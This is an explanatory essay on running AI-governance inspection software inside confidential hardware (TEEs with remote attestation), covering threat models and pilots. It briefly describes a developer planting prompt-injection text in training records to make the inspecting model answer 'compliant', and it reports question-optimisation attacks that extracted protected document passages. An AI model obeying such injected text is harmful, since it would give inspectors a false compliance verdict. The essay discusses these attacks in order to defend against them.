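# Confidential computing with attestation as a host for inspection software that reports only a verdict

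## What an answer-only inspection needs from the computer that runs it

Confidential computing runs a program so that the people who own and administer the machine can neither see the data it is working on nor change the program or its data. Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network, but data in use remained exposed because a processor normally needs its inputs in readable form, and anyone with enough control over the machine could read them too. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor whose code and data the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Through remote attestation, the chip can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded there, so that someone elsewhere can check that it is the program they expect.

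Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer such machines to cloud customers, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. These customers usually want to keep their data from the cloud provider. The machines also interest people who work on AI agreements, because two parties that distrust each other could use one to run a program that examines one side's secrets and releases only an answer.

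Suppose an AI developer has promised, under a law or a treaty, not to train its models on a prohibited dataset. Its training records (lists of files, samples of data, logs of each run) would show whether it kept that promise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, lists this among the facts a developer might demonstrate to a regulator without revealing its data or its model. The developer will not hand over the records, because they would also show a rival how it builds its models. So the developer (the inspected party) and the regulator or foreign government (the inspecting party) agree on a program, the inspector, which reads the records and gives one of three verdicts, "compliant", "violation" or "undetermined". The inspecting party may have a secret of its own, such as a list of telltale passages from the prohibited dataset,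 which would lose its value if the developer could see it and remove those passages from its records.

It is hard to find a computer that both sides can trust to run the inspector. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, explains that on an ordinary server the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines, can read and write everything in their memory. If the developer runs the server, the developer can read the secret tests, patch the inspector or write the "compliant" verdict itself. If the inspecting party runs the server, it can copy the records. If a cloud company runs the server, both sides have to trust that company's staff.

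Cryptography alone is not yet a practical option for inspection software that includes a large AI model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was too immature for the scale and speed that such models need. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a given model produced a given output without revealing the inputs, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), which came out of a fellowship at the research institute MIRI.

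For both sides to accept the verdict, the machine and the arrangements around it have to provide five guarantees:

1. No one can read the training records or the inspecting party's secret tests.
2. No one can alter the computation.
3. Both parties can check which program ran.
4. Nothing leaves except the verdict.
5. The records that the inspector reads are true and complete.

Guarantees 1 and 2 must hold even if the operator, meaning whoever has physical and administrative control of the server, tries to break them. The operator may be a third party, the developer, or the inspecting party.

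### Inside the protected region

AMD's SEV-SNP is a good worked example because its competitors differ from it mostly in naming and firmware details. It protects a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE that holds a whole virtual computer with its own operating system.

When such a virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random encryption key for it and loads the key into the memory controller. Software on the main processor cores cannot read that key, whatever its privileges. Data stay readable inside the chip, but the controller encrypts them on the way to the memory chips and decrypts them on the way back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory finds only ciphertext. The hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers each time the virtual machine pauses. AMD's first version, from 2016, lacked this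 protection, so a hypervisor could read secrets from the registers at every interruption.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because the hypervisor still controls which physical page of memory backs each address the virtual machine uses. Without decrypting anything, it could put back an old page or swap one page for another. To prevent this, SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and at which address the page belongs. Suppose the inspector keeps a running count of matches with the prohibited dataset at address A. To move A to a new page, the hypervisor has to register that page in the table, and the hardware then marks the page as not yet accepted by the virtual machine. When the inspector next reads A, the hardware finds the mark and raises an error, and the virtual machine should then shut down. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) states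 the principle that a virtual machine either reads back the value it last wrote or gets an exception.

The hardware also has to establish what it is protecting. While it builds the virtual machine, the Secure Processor computes a cryptographic hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. It works page by page:

new digest = Hash(previous digest, Hash(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

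Each step includes the previous step's result, so the final value, called the measurement, depends on every measured byte, its position and the order of loading. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, its operating system kernel and the kernel's start-up settings, the small initial file system, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover files that the machine later reads from disk or fetches over the network.

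### The signed report

A remote party cannot rely on a measurement that the operator could have made up, so the manufacturer fuses a secret into each chip. An AMD chip derives its signing key from that secret and its firmware version numbers, so the same chip signs with a different key if its firmware version changes. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key, signed with an intermediate key that AMD's root key certifies. The chip's secret and the manufacturer's certificate form the root of trust for every attestation.

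Reduced to its core, the signed report is:

signature = Sign(secret key; Hash(code), nonce)

Hash(code) is the measurement, which identifies the program. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only a holder of the secret key can produce it, so the signature ties the statement to a genuine chip. The nonce is a random number that the checking party picks for this one occasion and sends to the machine. The actual report also contains other information, such as the firmware versions and whether debugging is off, and the signature covers all of it.

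The nonce prevents replay. Suppose that in January the operator launches the genuine inspector, obtains a valid report and keeps a copy. In June it launches a doctored inspector and sends the January report, which has a valid signature and the right measurement. Without a nonce, nobody could tell that the report is five months old. The inspecting party therefore sends a fresh random number in June, which the report must contain, and the January report contains a different one. The operator cannot edit the old report without invalidating the signature, and a new report on the doctored program would carry the wrong measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the technique to AI systems that score grant applications, relies on the same binding of measurement and nonce.

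Even with a fresh nonce, the operator could run the genuine inspector alongside a doctored one, pass the nonce to the genuine one, and send the secret data to the doctored one. To prevent this, the genuine inspector generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts its public key into the attestation report along with the nonce. SEV-SNP reserves 64 bytes of the report for data that the program supplies, which is enough for a hash of both. Only the attested program can then decrypt data that a party encrypts to that public key.

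### One inspection from launch to verdict

The work begins before the server is switched on. Both parties read the inspector's source code, build the program for themselves and compute the measurement that they expect to see. The build has to come out identical to the byte, since a single embedded timestamp would change the hash. The developer encrypts its records and the inspecting party encrypts its tests, and each keeps its own decryption key. The secret tests have to travel as data in this way, because the developer is entitled to read the program itself. The session then runs in this order:

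1. Launch. The operator's hypervisor loads the inspector into a confidential virtual machine, and the chip measures it. Neither side's secrets are readable on the server yet.
2. Report. Each party sends a nonce. The inspector generates its key pair, asks the chip for a report to each party that includes the nonce and the public key, and sends the reports out.
3. Check. Each party follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the maker's root certificate. It should keep its own copy of the root, as someone who controls the network could otherwise substitute a false one. It also checks that the maker has not revoked the certificate. A valid signature shows only that genuine hardware produced the report, so the party then compares the measurement, the nonce, the firmware version and the debugging setting with what it expects.
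4. Release of keys. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the decryption key for its records to the inspector's public key and sends it. The inspecting party does the same with the key for its tests.
5. Computation. The inspector decrypts both sets of data inside the TEE and applies the tests to the records.
6. Output. The inspector releases its verdict. It can request a further report that contains a hash of the verdict, which ties the answer to the attested program. The machine then shuts down, and its memory keys go with it.

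The fourth step protects the secrets. A hostile hypervisor can launch any program, but Powell (2022) explains in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that attestation delays the decision about trust and leaves it to the owner of the virtual machine. An inspection has two owners of secrets, and either can refuse. This protection only works if the software waits for the check to finish before it loads sensitive data. Gloria Z warns that loading the data earlier leaves a window in which nobody outside has confirmed what is running.

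*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement. In its design, an auditor loads test data into a TEE and a model provider loads model weights, without either revealing its data to the other. They then run a safety benchmark inside the TEE and publish the attested result in a public registry. This audit examines a finished model, while the running example examines training records, but in both cases each party keeps something secret from the other.

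### The products and the boundaries their makers draw

Three kinds of hardware could host the inspector. They differ in how much software runs inside the protected region. Their makers also differ, though less than one might expect, in which attacks they promise to stop.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on the market since 2015, protect a single part of an application, called the enclave. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. The processor reserves a region of memory at start-up and refuses access to every other program, including the operating system and the hypervisor. A special enclave supplied by Intel, the quoting enclave, uses the device's private key to turn local reports into signed statements that outsiders can check. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware,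 firmware and software that has to work correctly for the guarantees to hold, is small. It consists of the processor with its microcode, the quoting enclave and the application's protected code. However, early trusted execution environments such as SGX had tight memory limits and needed purpose-built software. An enclave would therefore suit an inspection program that compares file hashes with a list, but not one that reads documents with a large AI model.

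Confidential virtual machines take the opposite approach and put a complete operating system inside the protected boundary. Intel's white paper on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) lists what the protected machine has to trust: the processor hardware, a signed Intel software module that manages the protected machines, the signed Intel code that loads that module, and a quoting enclave. The machine does not have to trust the server's start-up firmware, the host operating system and hypervisor, any attached device, or the platform's administrator. AMD makes nearly the same division for SEV-SNP. It treats the chip, the Secure Processor and the software inside the virtual machine as trusted, and assumes that everything else may be malicious and may conspire. Ordinary software runs in such a machine without changes, which is a large practical advantage for all but the simplest inspection software.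 But the inspection also depends on the virtual machine's own kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can compromise it.

Both companies also publish what they do not defend against. Neither protects a virtual machine from an operator that refuses to run it. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus while the machine is running, and does not specifically prevent side channels through shared parts of the processor. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or memory traffic, from which an observer can work out secret data. AMD advises developers to write sensitive code so that it gives off no such signal. Intel takes the same position in *TDXRay* (2026), its response to research on what a malicious host can infer from memory accesses. It says software inside the TEE can mitigate the problem by following Intel's guidance. In the running example, whoever writes the inspector therefore has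 a substantial duty to prevent these leaks. If the program accesses different memory when it finds a match, the operator may learn something about the records or the secret tests without decrypting either.

In its white paper, Intel describes TDX as adding some defence against people who capture or modify memory contents, but none against someone who physically replays old contents. Researchers later read secrets with a memory interposer, a small device between the processor and its memory. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In its response to the same research, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

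This exclusion makes sense in the market the companies built the products for. As Asad and colleagues note, one company usually both runs the hypervisor and owns the building. The design treats that company's software as untrusted but relies on the company not to attach probes to the machine. A cloud provider that attached them could lose customers. In an inspection, the server may stand in the developer's own building, where the person with physical access works for the party whose conduct is in question, and the makers' threat model does not cover that case.

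Nvidia's confidential mode for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, works only as an extension of a confidential virtual machine. An inspector that includes a large AI model will normally need this mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper on two generations of its chips, describes the mechanism. The GPU has its own key fused into the silicon and produces its own attestation report. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on session keys, then exchange encrypted data through a staging area in ordinary memory. Programs may run on the GPU only after its attestation has succeeded. The mode switches off the performance counters because they could reveal what the chip is doing.

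The trust boundary includes the GPU, its signed firmware and the whole confidential virtual machine. Nvidia treats denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the system, counts opening the chip package to probe the memory inside as one such attack. Data in that memory must be readable while the GPU works on them. Nvidia does aim to stop what it calls basic physical attacks, and one of its stated goals is to prevent interposers on the memory bus from leaking data. But the main processor encrypts the server's ordinary memory, and AMD and Intel both treat live interposer attacks on that memory as out of scope, so adding a GPU gives an inspector no further protection against them. The virtual machine also has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the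 virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection as well.

A large model may be spread over several GPUs, so the links between them also need protection. Data cross those links unencrypted on Nvidia's Hopper generation in the mode that assigns eight GPUs to one virtual machine. The later Blackwell generation encrypts the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the result as one boundary, which a remote party checks through an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that this check is incomplete on Blackwell B300 servers, where a customer can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the links are healthy, but cannot tie the software that manages the links, or its routing tables, to the attestation evidence.

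Outsiders also have difficulty judging how well the GPU mode works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, found few public specifications and mostly closed firmware, and had to infer much of the design by intercepting messages between components. They could not tell from Nvidia's talks and patents which of two internal processors produces the attestation report. They reasonably considered the answer immaterial to security, since both processors are inside the boundary, but two rivals who need to be satisfied that the machine is sound will have many such questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, as the most relevant product for AI governance because its TEE is on the AI chip itself. It still says that attestation on AI chips needs research and development before governments could rely on it.

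### What the hardware leaves to software and procedure

The entries below show how responsibility for the five guarantees is divided. Those for guarantees 1 to 3 describe what the makers aim to provide, within the boundaries set out above.

| Guarantee | Part of the TEE's design? | What has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No one reads the records or secret tests | Yes | Isolation, memory encryption, release of keys only after the check |
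| 2. No one alters the computation | Yes | Integrity checks on memory and processor state |
| 3. Both parties can check which program ran | Yes | Measurement and signed report |
| 4. Nothing leaves except the verdict | No | The inspector's code, a fixed list of verdicts, control of outgoing connections |
| 5. The records are true and complete | No | Commitments made in advance, outside evidence, procedure |

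Even guarantee 3 rests on accepting the chip maker's word for its own keys, which a rival state may not want to do.

Software has to provide guarantee 4 because a TEE does not restrict what its own program sends out. A confidential virtual machine must share some memory with the outside to use a disk or a network, and the program inside decides what goes there. Gloria Z points out that if the code sends all its data to another server, it has destroyed confidentiality without anyone breaking the hardware's encryption. The measurement would correctly identify that program but not show what it does, so somebody must have read and understood the code first.

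Guarantee 5 concerns what happened before the session. The developer prepares the records, and if it leaves out a training run or edits a log, all six steps still succeed and the inspector returns a properly attested "compliant", because the signature covers the program but not the accuracy of its inputs. A commitment, a hash published in advance that fixes the records without revealing them, can stop the developer from swapping them later, but it cannot show that they were accurate to begin with. The operator can also start a second virtual machine beside the first, as Gloria Z points out, and an attestation of one reveals nothing about what the other is doing.

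The makers also decline to guarantee availability, which matters more here than in a cloud. A cloud customer whose machine stops will notice and can go elsewhere. A developer that runs the server and expects a "violation" can cut the power or block the message carrying the verdict, leaving the inspecting party with none of the three verdicts. The agreement must therefore state beforehand how to count an unfinished session. It also helps if the inspection software encrypts its verdict for the inspecting party and makes all three answers the same length, so that an operator cannot tell which ones to block.

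## The case for running inspections on confidential hardware already on sale

Supporters of this approach argue that inspections could use confidential processors today because they are already in data centres, whereas chips designed specially to verify AI agreements would take a long time to develop and produce. Confidential processors run large AI models only a little more slowly than unprotected machines do. Companies also sell private AI services that depend on these processors, so the chip makers have customers who want flaws fixed.

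The argument compares imperfect hardware with what the parties would otherwise do, so the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for sharing data privately, every outside evaluation of a proprietary model before 2026 required either the company to hand over its model or the evaluator to hand over its tests. Similarly, without a protected machine for inspecting training records, either the developer has to show its records or the regulator has to take the developer's word.

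### A model as the trusted third party

Two people who distrust each other can give their secrets to a third person whom both trust. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argued that a capable AI model could take that role. They call the arrangement a trusted capable model environment. In their notation, n parties hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to learn

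y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

for a function F that they have agreed on. The answer must be correct, and the computation must not expose one party's data to another. Cryptographic protocols can do this when someone can write F as a precise calculation. "Do these logs show training on the prohibited dataset?" is hard to write that way, because file names change, passages turn up in paraphrase, and engineers describe the same thing in different words. A language model can answer it approximately.

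The paper illustrates the idea with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They have to agree on four things:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma;
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
- input limits, here that A and B are 32-bit integers;
- output limits, here that only those two words may come out.

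The environment must also be stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing from the data once it has answered. Otherwise, details from one developer's records could leak when the same machine inspects a rival. Both parties must be able to verify that the environment is using the agreed model, prompt and limits, and the model has to be good enough at the task for both to accept its answers.

Running a model-based inspection on confidential hardware gives a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic protocol, which comes with a mathematical proof. The inspection's correctness and privacy depend partly on how the model behaves. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove such a system correct, because ordinary language often defines the task too loosely.

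In early 2025, they thought that people could build such environments from existing TEEs, but they listed several limitations. Enclaves were limited in size and awkward to manage. Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs, unlike ordinary processors, did not keep data confidential in their own memory. They also had no mechanism to ensure statelessness, so an operator would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between jobs. Full attestation required the parties to share all the deployment code, often including proprietary libraries and the model itself, which in practice restricted them to open models. An opponent can search a copy of an open model offline for inputs that fool it.

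Model size has become less of an obstacle because confidential machines now run models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But data in the GPU's memory are still readable while the chip processes them, and proprietary code again caused problems in a 2026 pilot with a Google model.

### The auditor in a box

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) turned the idea into a protocol that two parties could follow, with open-source code and an online demonstration. The protocol begins with a plan that lists what goes into the TEE, what happens to it there and what comes out. Some steps are Python code, which both parties sign word for word. Others give a named open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) written instructions that both parties have also signed. Neither party can change the plan without the other's signature.

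A plan for inspecting the training records might have three steps. Python code first compares the hashes of the developer's files with those of the prohibited dataset. A model then searches the text samples for the inspecting party's telltale passages. Finally, more Python code turns the results into "compliant", "violation" or "undetermined".

The kind of session described earlier uses a new key pair each time. Rinberg's design for monitoring over longer periods instead seals the TEE's private key to one program on one chip, so the same program can recover the key after a restart. A developer could then encrypt its logs for the inspector during a training run and store them until the inspection. If that chip failed, the encrypted copies would become unreadable.

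The developer also needs protection against tests it cannot see. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, Penchas, Rinberg and G.Z. (2026) address a similar problem in AI companies' monitoring of customers' chats. Rinberg points out that the same classifier can look for biological weapons or for political affiliation, depending on a description that customers never see. Under the proposed protocol, the company and the customer sign an agreed scope. The TEE checks every query against that scope and runs only those within it. Any change to the scope requires both signatures again.

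A regulator could misuse its secret tests in the same way. It could hide a description of a training technique among the telltale passages and learn from the verdict whether the developer uses it. The developer is not allowed to read the tests, but it can insist that every test be a passage from the prohibited dataset. The inspector can enforce that rule before it opens the training records. If both sides have agreed on a fixed copy of the dataset, ordinary code can check exactly whether each test appears in it. Otherwise a model has to judge, and it may be wrong.

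At the end, a filter written in ordinary code controls what leaves the TEE. In its strictest form, it releases one bit per run, whatever the model has done. If the filter can return one of three verdicts, it releases at most about 1.6 bits.

The inspector will sometimes be wrong. It might report a violation because a passage from the prohibited dataset also appears in a book that the developer had licensed. Rinberg reasons that evidence of a mistaken flag must exist somewhere, and that the accused party has every reason to produce it. That party can propose a small correction to the data or a further question, and the TEE evaluates either one under signed instructions. A public ledger records failed appeals, so others can see when a party keeps trying edits until one defeats the classifier. Rinberg expects this appeals process to settle almost any dispute, and concludes that designers can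 accept a classifier that flags too much.

That seems too optimistic for training records. The developer may have no record of where a passage came from, and an agreement could hardly let it correct its records after they have produced a "violation", since the records are the evidence. Appeals would probably have to rely on further questions.

A developer that wants to cheat could put text in its records that instructs the model to answer "compliant", a trick called prompt injection. Because the model is open-weight, the developer can practice on its own copy until the trick works. Rinberg suggests that the plan name several models, that the TEE pick one at random for each run, and that each side put its own secret detector in front of the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a simpler precaution for grant applications, in which software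 strips hidden text from a document before the model reads it and records what it found.

### What the prototypes achieved

Researchers have built several parts of this design. In *Attestable Audits*, a University of Cambridge group ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's form of TEE, without a GPU. They reduced the model's parameters to 4-bit precision to save memory. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam-style questions, summarisation and toxic chat, and then repeated the runs on ordinary machines.

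| Setting | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, model at 16-bit precision | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it more than doubled the cost because the group had to rent a larger machine to have four cores left for the enclave. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost about 48 times as much per token, which is a word or part of a word. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, an inspector would need more than six days to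 process a million tokens of training logs.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version of what Shumailov and colleagues had described, this time with a GPU. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. In one task, outsiders asked a model questions about a private document, parts of which the owner had marked as sensitive. When the researchers optimised the questions to extract those parts, two of the models disclosed them word for word every time, and the third did so 57% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. These defences reduced the disclosure rate to about 1%, but also lowered the models' accuracy on unrelated test questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

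The TEE could not have prevented those leaks, because the sensitive details were in the model's answers. This is a strong reason to prefer Rinberg's fixed output filter, since an inspector limited to three verdicts cannot output a passage from the records, even if someone has manipulated its model.

Duddu and He also dealt with two signals that an operator could observe from outside: response time and memory traffic. Longer answers take more time, so their model always generates the same number of tokens and the software discards the padding. When the model searches a collection of documents, it reads every one in a fixed order to hide which document mattered from anyone watching memory traffic. An observer guessing among the documents accessed picked a relevant one 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 5% of the time with the fixed order. But the work grows in proportion to the number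 of documents, and Duddu and He consider more than 100,000 prohibitive. The records of a large training run could exceed that, in which case the parties would have to inspect a sample or accept weaker concealment.

Neither of these prototypes involved two organisations with real secrets to protect. OpenMined had tested cooperation between organisations in a 2024 pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using its PySyft software to coordinate the enclaves and the approvals. The pilot deliberately used only harmless, public material, testing GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows from a public biology dataset. It helped to identify missing security features.

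*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a pilot in which outside organisations tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its parameters or showing Google their prompts. The model ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and an H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

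*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. One party launches the enclave but gains no special power over it except to turn it off. Both parties check the attestation, upload their encrypted material and review each other's code, which runs only after both have approved it. A party may black out trade secrets in its code, and the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This would help an inspecting party keep part of its test method secret as well as its test data.

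The pilot did not fully follow this procedure. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some code would remain uninspected. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system image because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google helped check the evidence while also owning the model and running the cloud. AVERI also received the model's responses for its staff to grade, so much more than a verdict left the enclave.

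These compromises may be reasonable when a company wants to assure an evaluator that test questions will not end up in its training data. A foreign government that suspected the company of cheating would have little reason to accept them. Still, the pilot showed that two organisations will entrust real secrets to such a machine, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delayed the work more than slow computation did.

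### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential GPUs avoid most of the performance penalty that the Cambridge group incurred. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The measurements appeared on the blog of Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI hosting and so has an interest in low figures. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. Confidential mode made ordinary use 6.7% slower. The same tests also showed an 11.1% slowdown in ordinary use, apparently with a different model.

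The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The delay comes from encrypting the data and instructions that pass between the main processor and the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions, but the software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single command, so few encrypted transfers are needed. When Pour Demain attached a tool that copies out the model's internal activity, the software had to issue the instructions one by one, and the slowdown for GLM-5.1 rose to 33.4%.

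An inspector that reads training records does not need that tool, so at the lower figure of 6.7%, a 100-hour job would take about 107 hours. An audit of a model's internal computations, like the one proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026), would currently have a larger slowdown. The 6.7% probably does not include the slowdown from encrypting the links between GPUs, since the H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which leaves those links unencrypted.

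Hardware attestation adds very little running time. Duddu and He measured an overhead of 0.07% to 0.13% in their document task, plus about a minute at the start to hash the model. Their content checks added far more, because a model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question and the model that checked the answer took another 8.6 seconds. Even so, the system was much faster than cryptographic alternatives, which can take minutes to produce a single token.

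### Customers who already pay

Gloria Z. makes the commercial part of the argument by pointing to private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, which follow a common pattern. The user's app checks a TEE's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, so the company running the service cannot read the request. The company also publishes its source code or a log of its software releases. This lets outsiders find out which program a measurement stands for, and makes it hard for the company to give a targeted user a doctored version.

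An auditor could check these servers much as the user's app does. Gloria Z argues that if AI companies have already built this system for their customers, a regulator would only have to add its own checklist, instead of persuading the companies to install expensive compliance equipment. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems. Their software is complicated, their largest models do not fit into one TEE, and they have to let outsiders examine their code without revealing trade secrets.

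There are signs of this demand beyond her four examples. Google Cloud sells Confidential Space, a service that lets organisations analyse data jointly on Intel TDX machines, and has announced a version with H100 GPUs. TikTok offers an open-source framework for evaluating AI models inside TDX or AMD's SEV, so that a developer can prove a model's performance without revealing the model. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) presents a private chat system, built at Stanford, in which the remote machine first proves that it has a genuine H100 in confidential mode.

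Security professionals also review commercial services. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, but its review excluded the confidential computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, so it did not test the chip protection that part of Google's system relies on. An audit of WhatsApp's system pointed out settings that the attestation measurement did not cover.

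Commercial demand will probably keep improving the software, the GPU support and the published documentation. There is much less reason to expect it to produce servers that stay secure in the possession of the party under inspection. Customers worry about a dishonest cloud employee or a company that keeps their chats, and Gloria Z accepts that a company gains little from also defending its service against a hostile state. Intel's and AMD's refusal to defend against memory interposers supports her view.

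Gloria Z has further reservations about using TEEs for treaties. She thinks a state could fairly easily extract keys by tapping the memory bus. She is most concerned about the keys that chip makers put into their products, because anyone who obtained such a key, or could certify a new one, could sign a valid report for any program without having the chip. She sees no settled solution to this problem, though she thinks enough testing and money could fix most of the security flaws.

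Gloria Z also warns about undeclared computing power. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its operator hides 1% of this capacity. The hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, so in about 100 days it reaches 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI. A developer could use that capacity for a training run that it leaves out of its records. She still recommends building on the commercial products while moving towards chips whose designs outsiders can examine.

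### The opponent that no prototype has faced

The experiments behind these systems measured speed, accuracy and leaks through a model's answers, and none reported an attempt to break the hardware. *Attestable Audits* includes physical attackers among its adversaries but relies on the enclave's isolation and memory encryption to stop them. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks on the TEE from their scope. The procedure Trask and colleagues describe depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user.

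Rinberg's demonstration is at an earlier stage. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no counterparty has seriously tried to break it. Rinberg says a deployment between the United States and China would need a much more careful study of hardware and software weaknesses than one between two users who both trust Amazon.

A state that ran the server, or backed the developer running it, could buy identical machines and practise attacking them for months. It could put pressure on a chip maker within its jurisdiction, and it would have no cloud customers to lose if caught. It would also have reason to keep a successful attack secret. With an extracted signing key, it could send the inspecting party a validly signed "compliant" verdict after every inspection, and the inspecting party might never find out. The operators in the pilots wanted the inspection to succeed, so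 the pilots provide no estimate of how long the protection would hold against such a state.

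## The case for using confidential hardware only inside jointly guarded facilities

Chip makers do not promise that a confidential processor will withstand an operator who attaches probes to it. One response is to put the inspector's machine in a building that neither party can enter alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) describes how this could work. It calls confidential computing extremely useful for verification but argues that nobody should rely on rules built into hardware once a capable state has unrestricted physical access to it.

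The protection an inspection needs depends on the secrets involved. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing confidential computing probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but would not assume that it can protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by great powers. A domestic regulator inspecting an ordinary company might therefore accept a cloud server, while a foreign government inspecting a laboratory that also does military work would need stronger protection.

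### Who should hold the machine

A developer that kept the server could try to extract the secret tests or forge a "compliant" verdict, while an inspecting party that kept it could try to extract the records or forge a "violation". Harack adds that some tests, such as those of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, need protection because they contain dangerous knowledge.

If a third party alone holds the machine, both sides must trust it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) relies on a commercial version of this arrangement, treating a cloud company's data centre as a disinterested third party because the company has its reputation and revenue to lose. That assumption is weaker between rival states, since a government may be able to compel a cloud company in its jurisdiction to cooperate.

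| Who holds the machine | Developer's training records | Inspecting party's secret tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No new exposure | Developer may read them | Developer may forge "compliant" |
| Inspecting party | Inspecting party may copy them | No new exposure | Inspecting party may forge "violation" |
| Third party alone | Holder may copy or leak them | Holder may copy or leak them | Holder may falsify it for either side |
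| Both parties jointly, in a neutral country | At risk if the inspecting party evades the joint controls or the host seizes the site | At risk if the developer evades the joint controls or the host seizes the site | At risk if anyone gets past the joint controls |

Harack and colleagues favour the last arrangement, which they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. A third state or an international institution runs it, both parties inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Ideally the host country is not closely aligned with either party.

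The host can still seize the building by force, restrict which people and equipment reach it, and monitor signals that come out, so each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data. A developer that expected a "violation" could abuse that right, so the agreement's rule for unfinished sessions would have to cover a wipe. Having several sites in different countries would help, because no single host could then extract concessions by threatening to shut down its site, and the parties could repeat a disputed inspection elsewhere.

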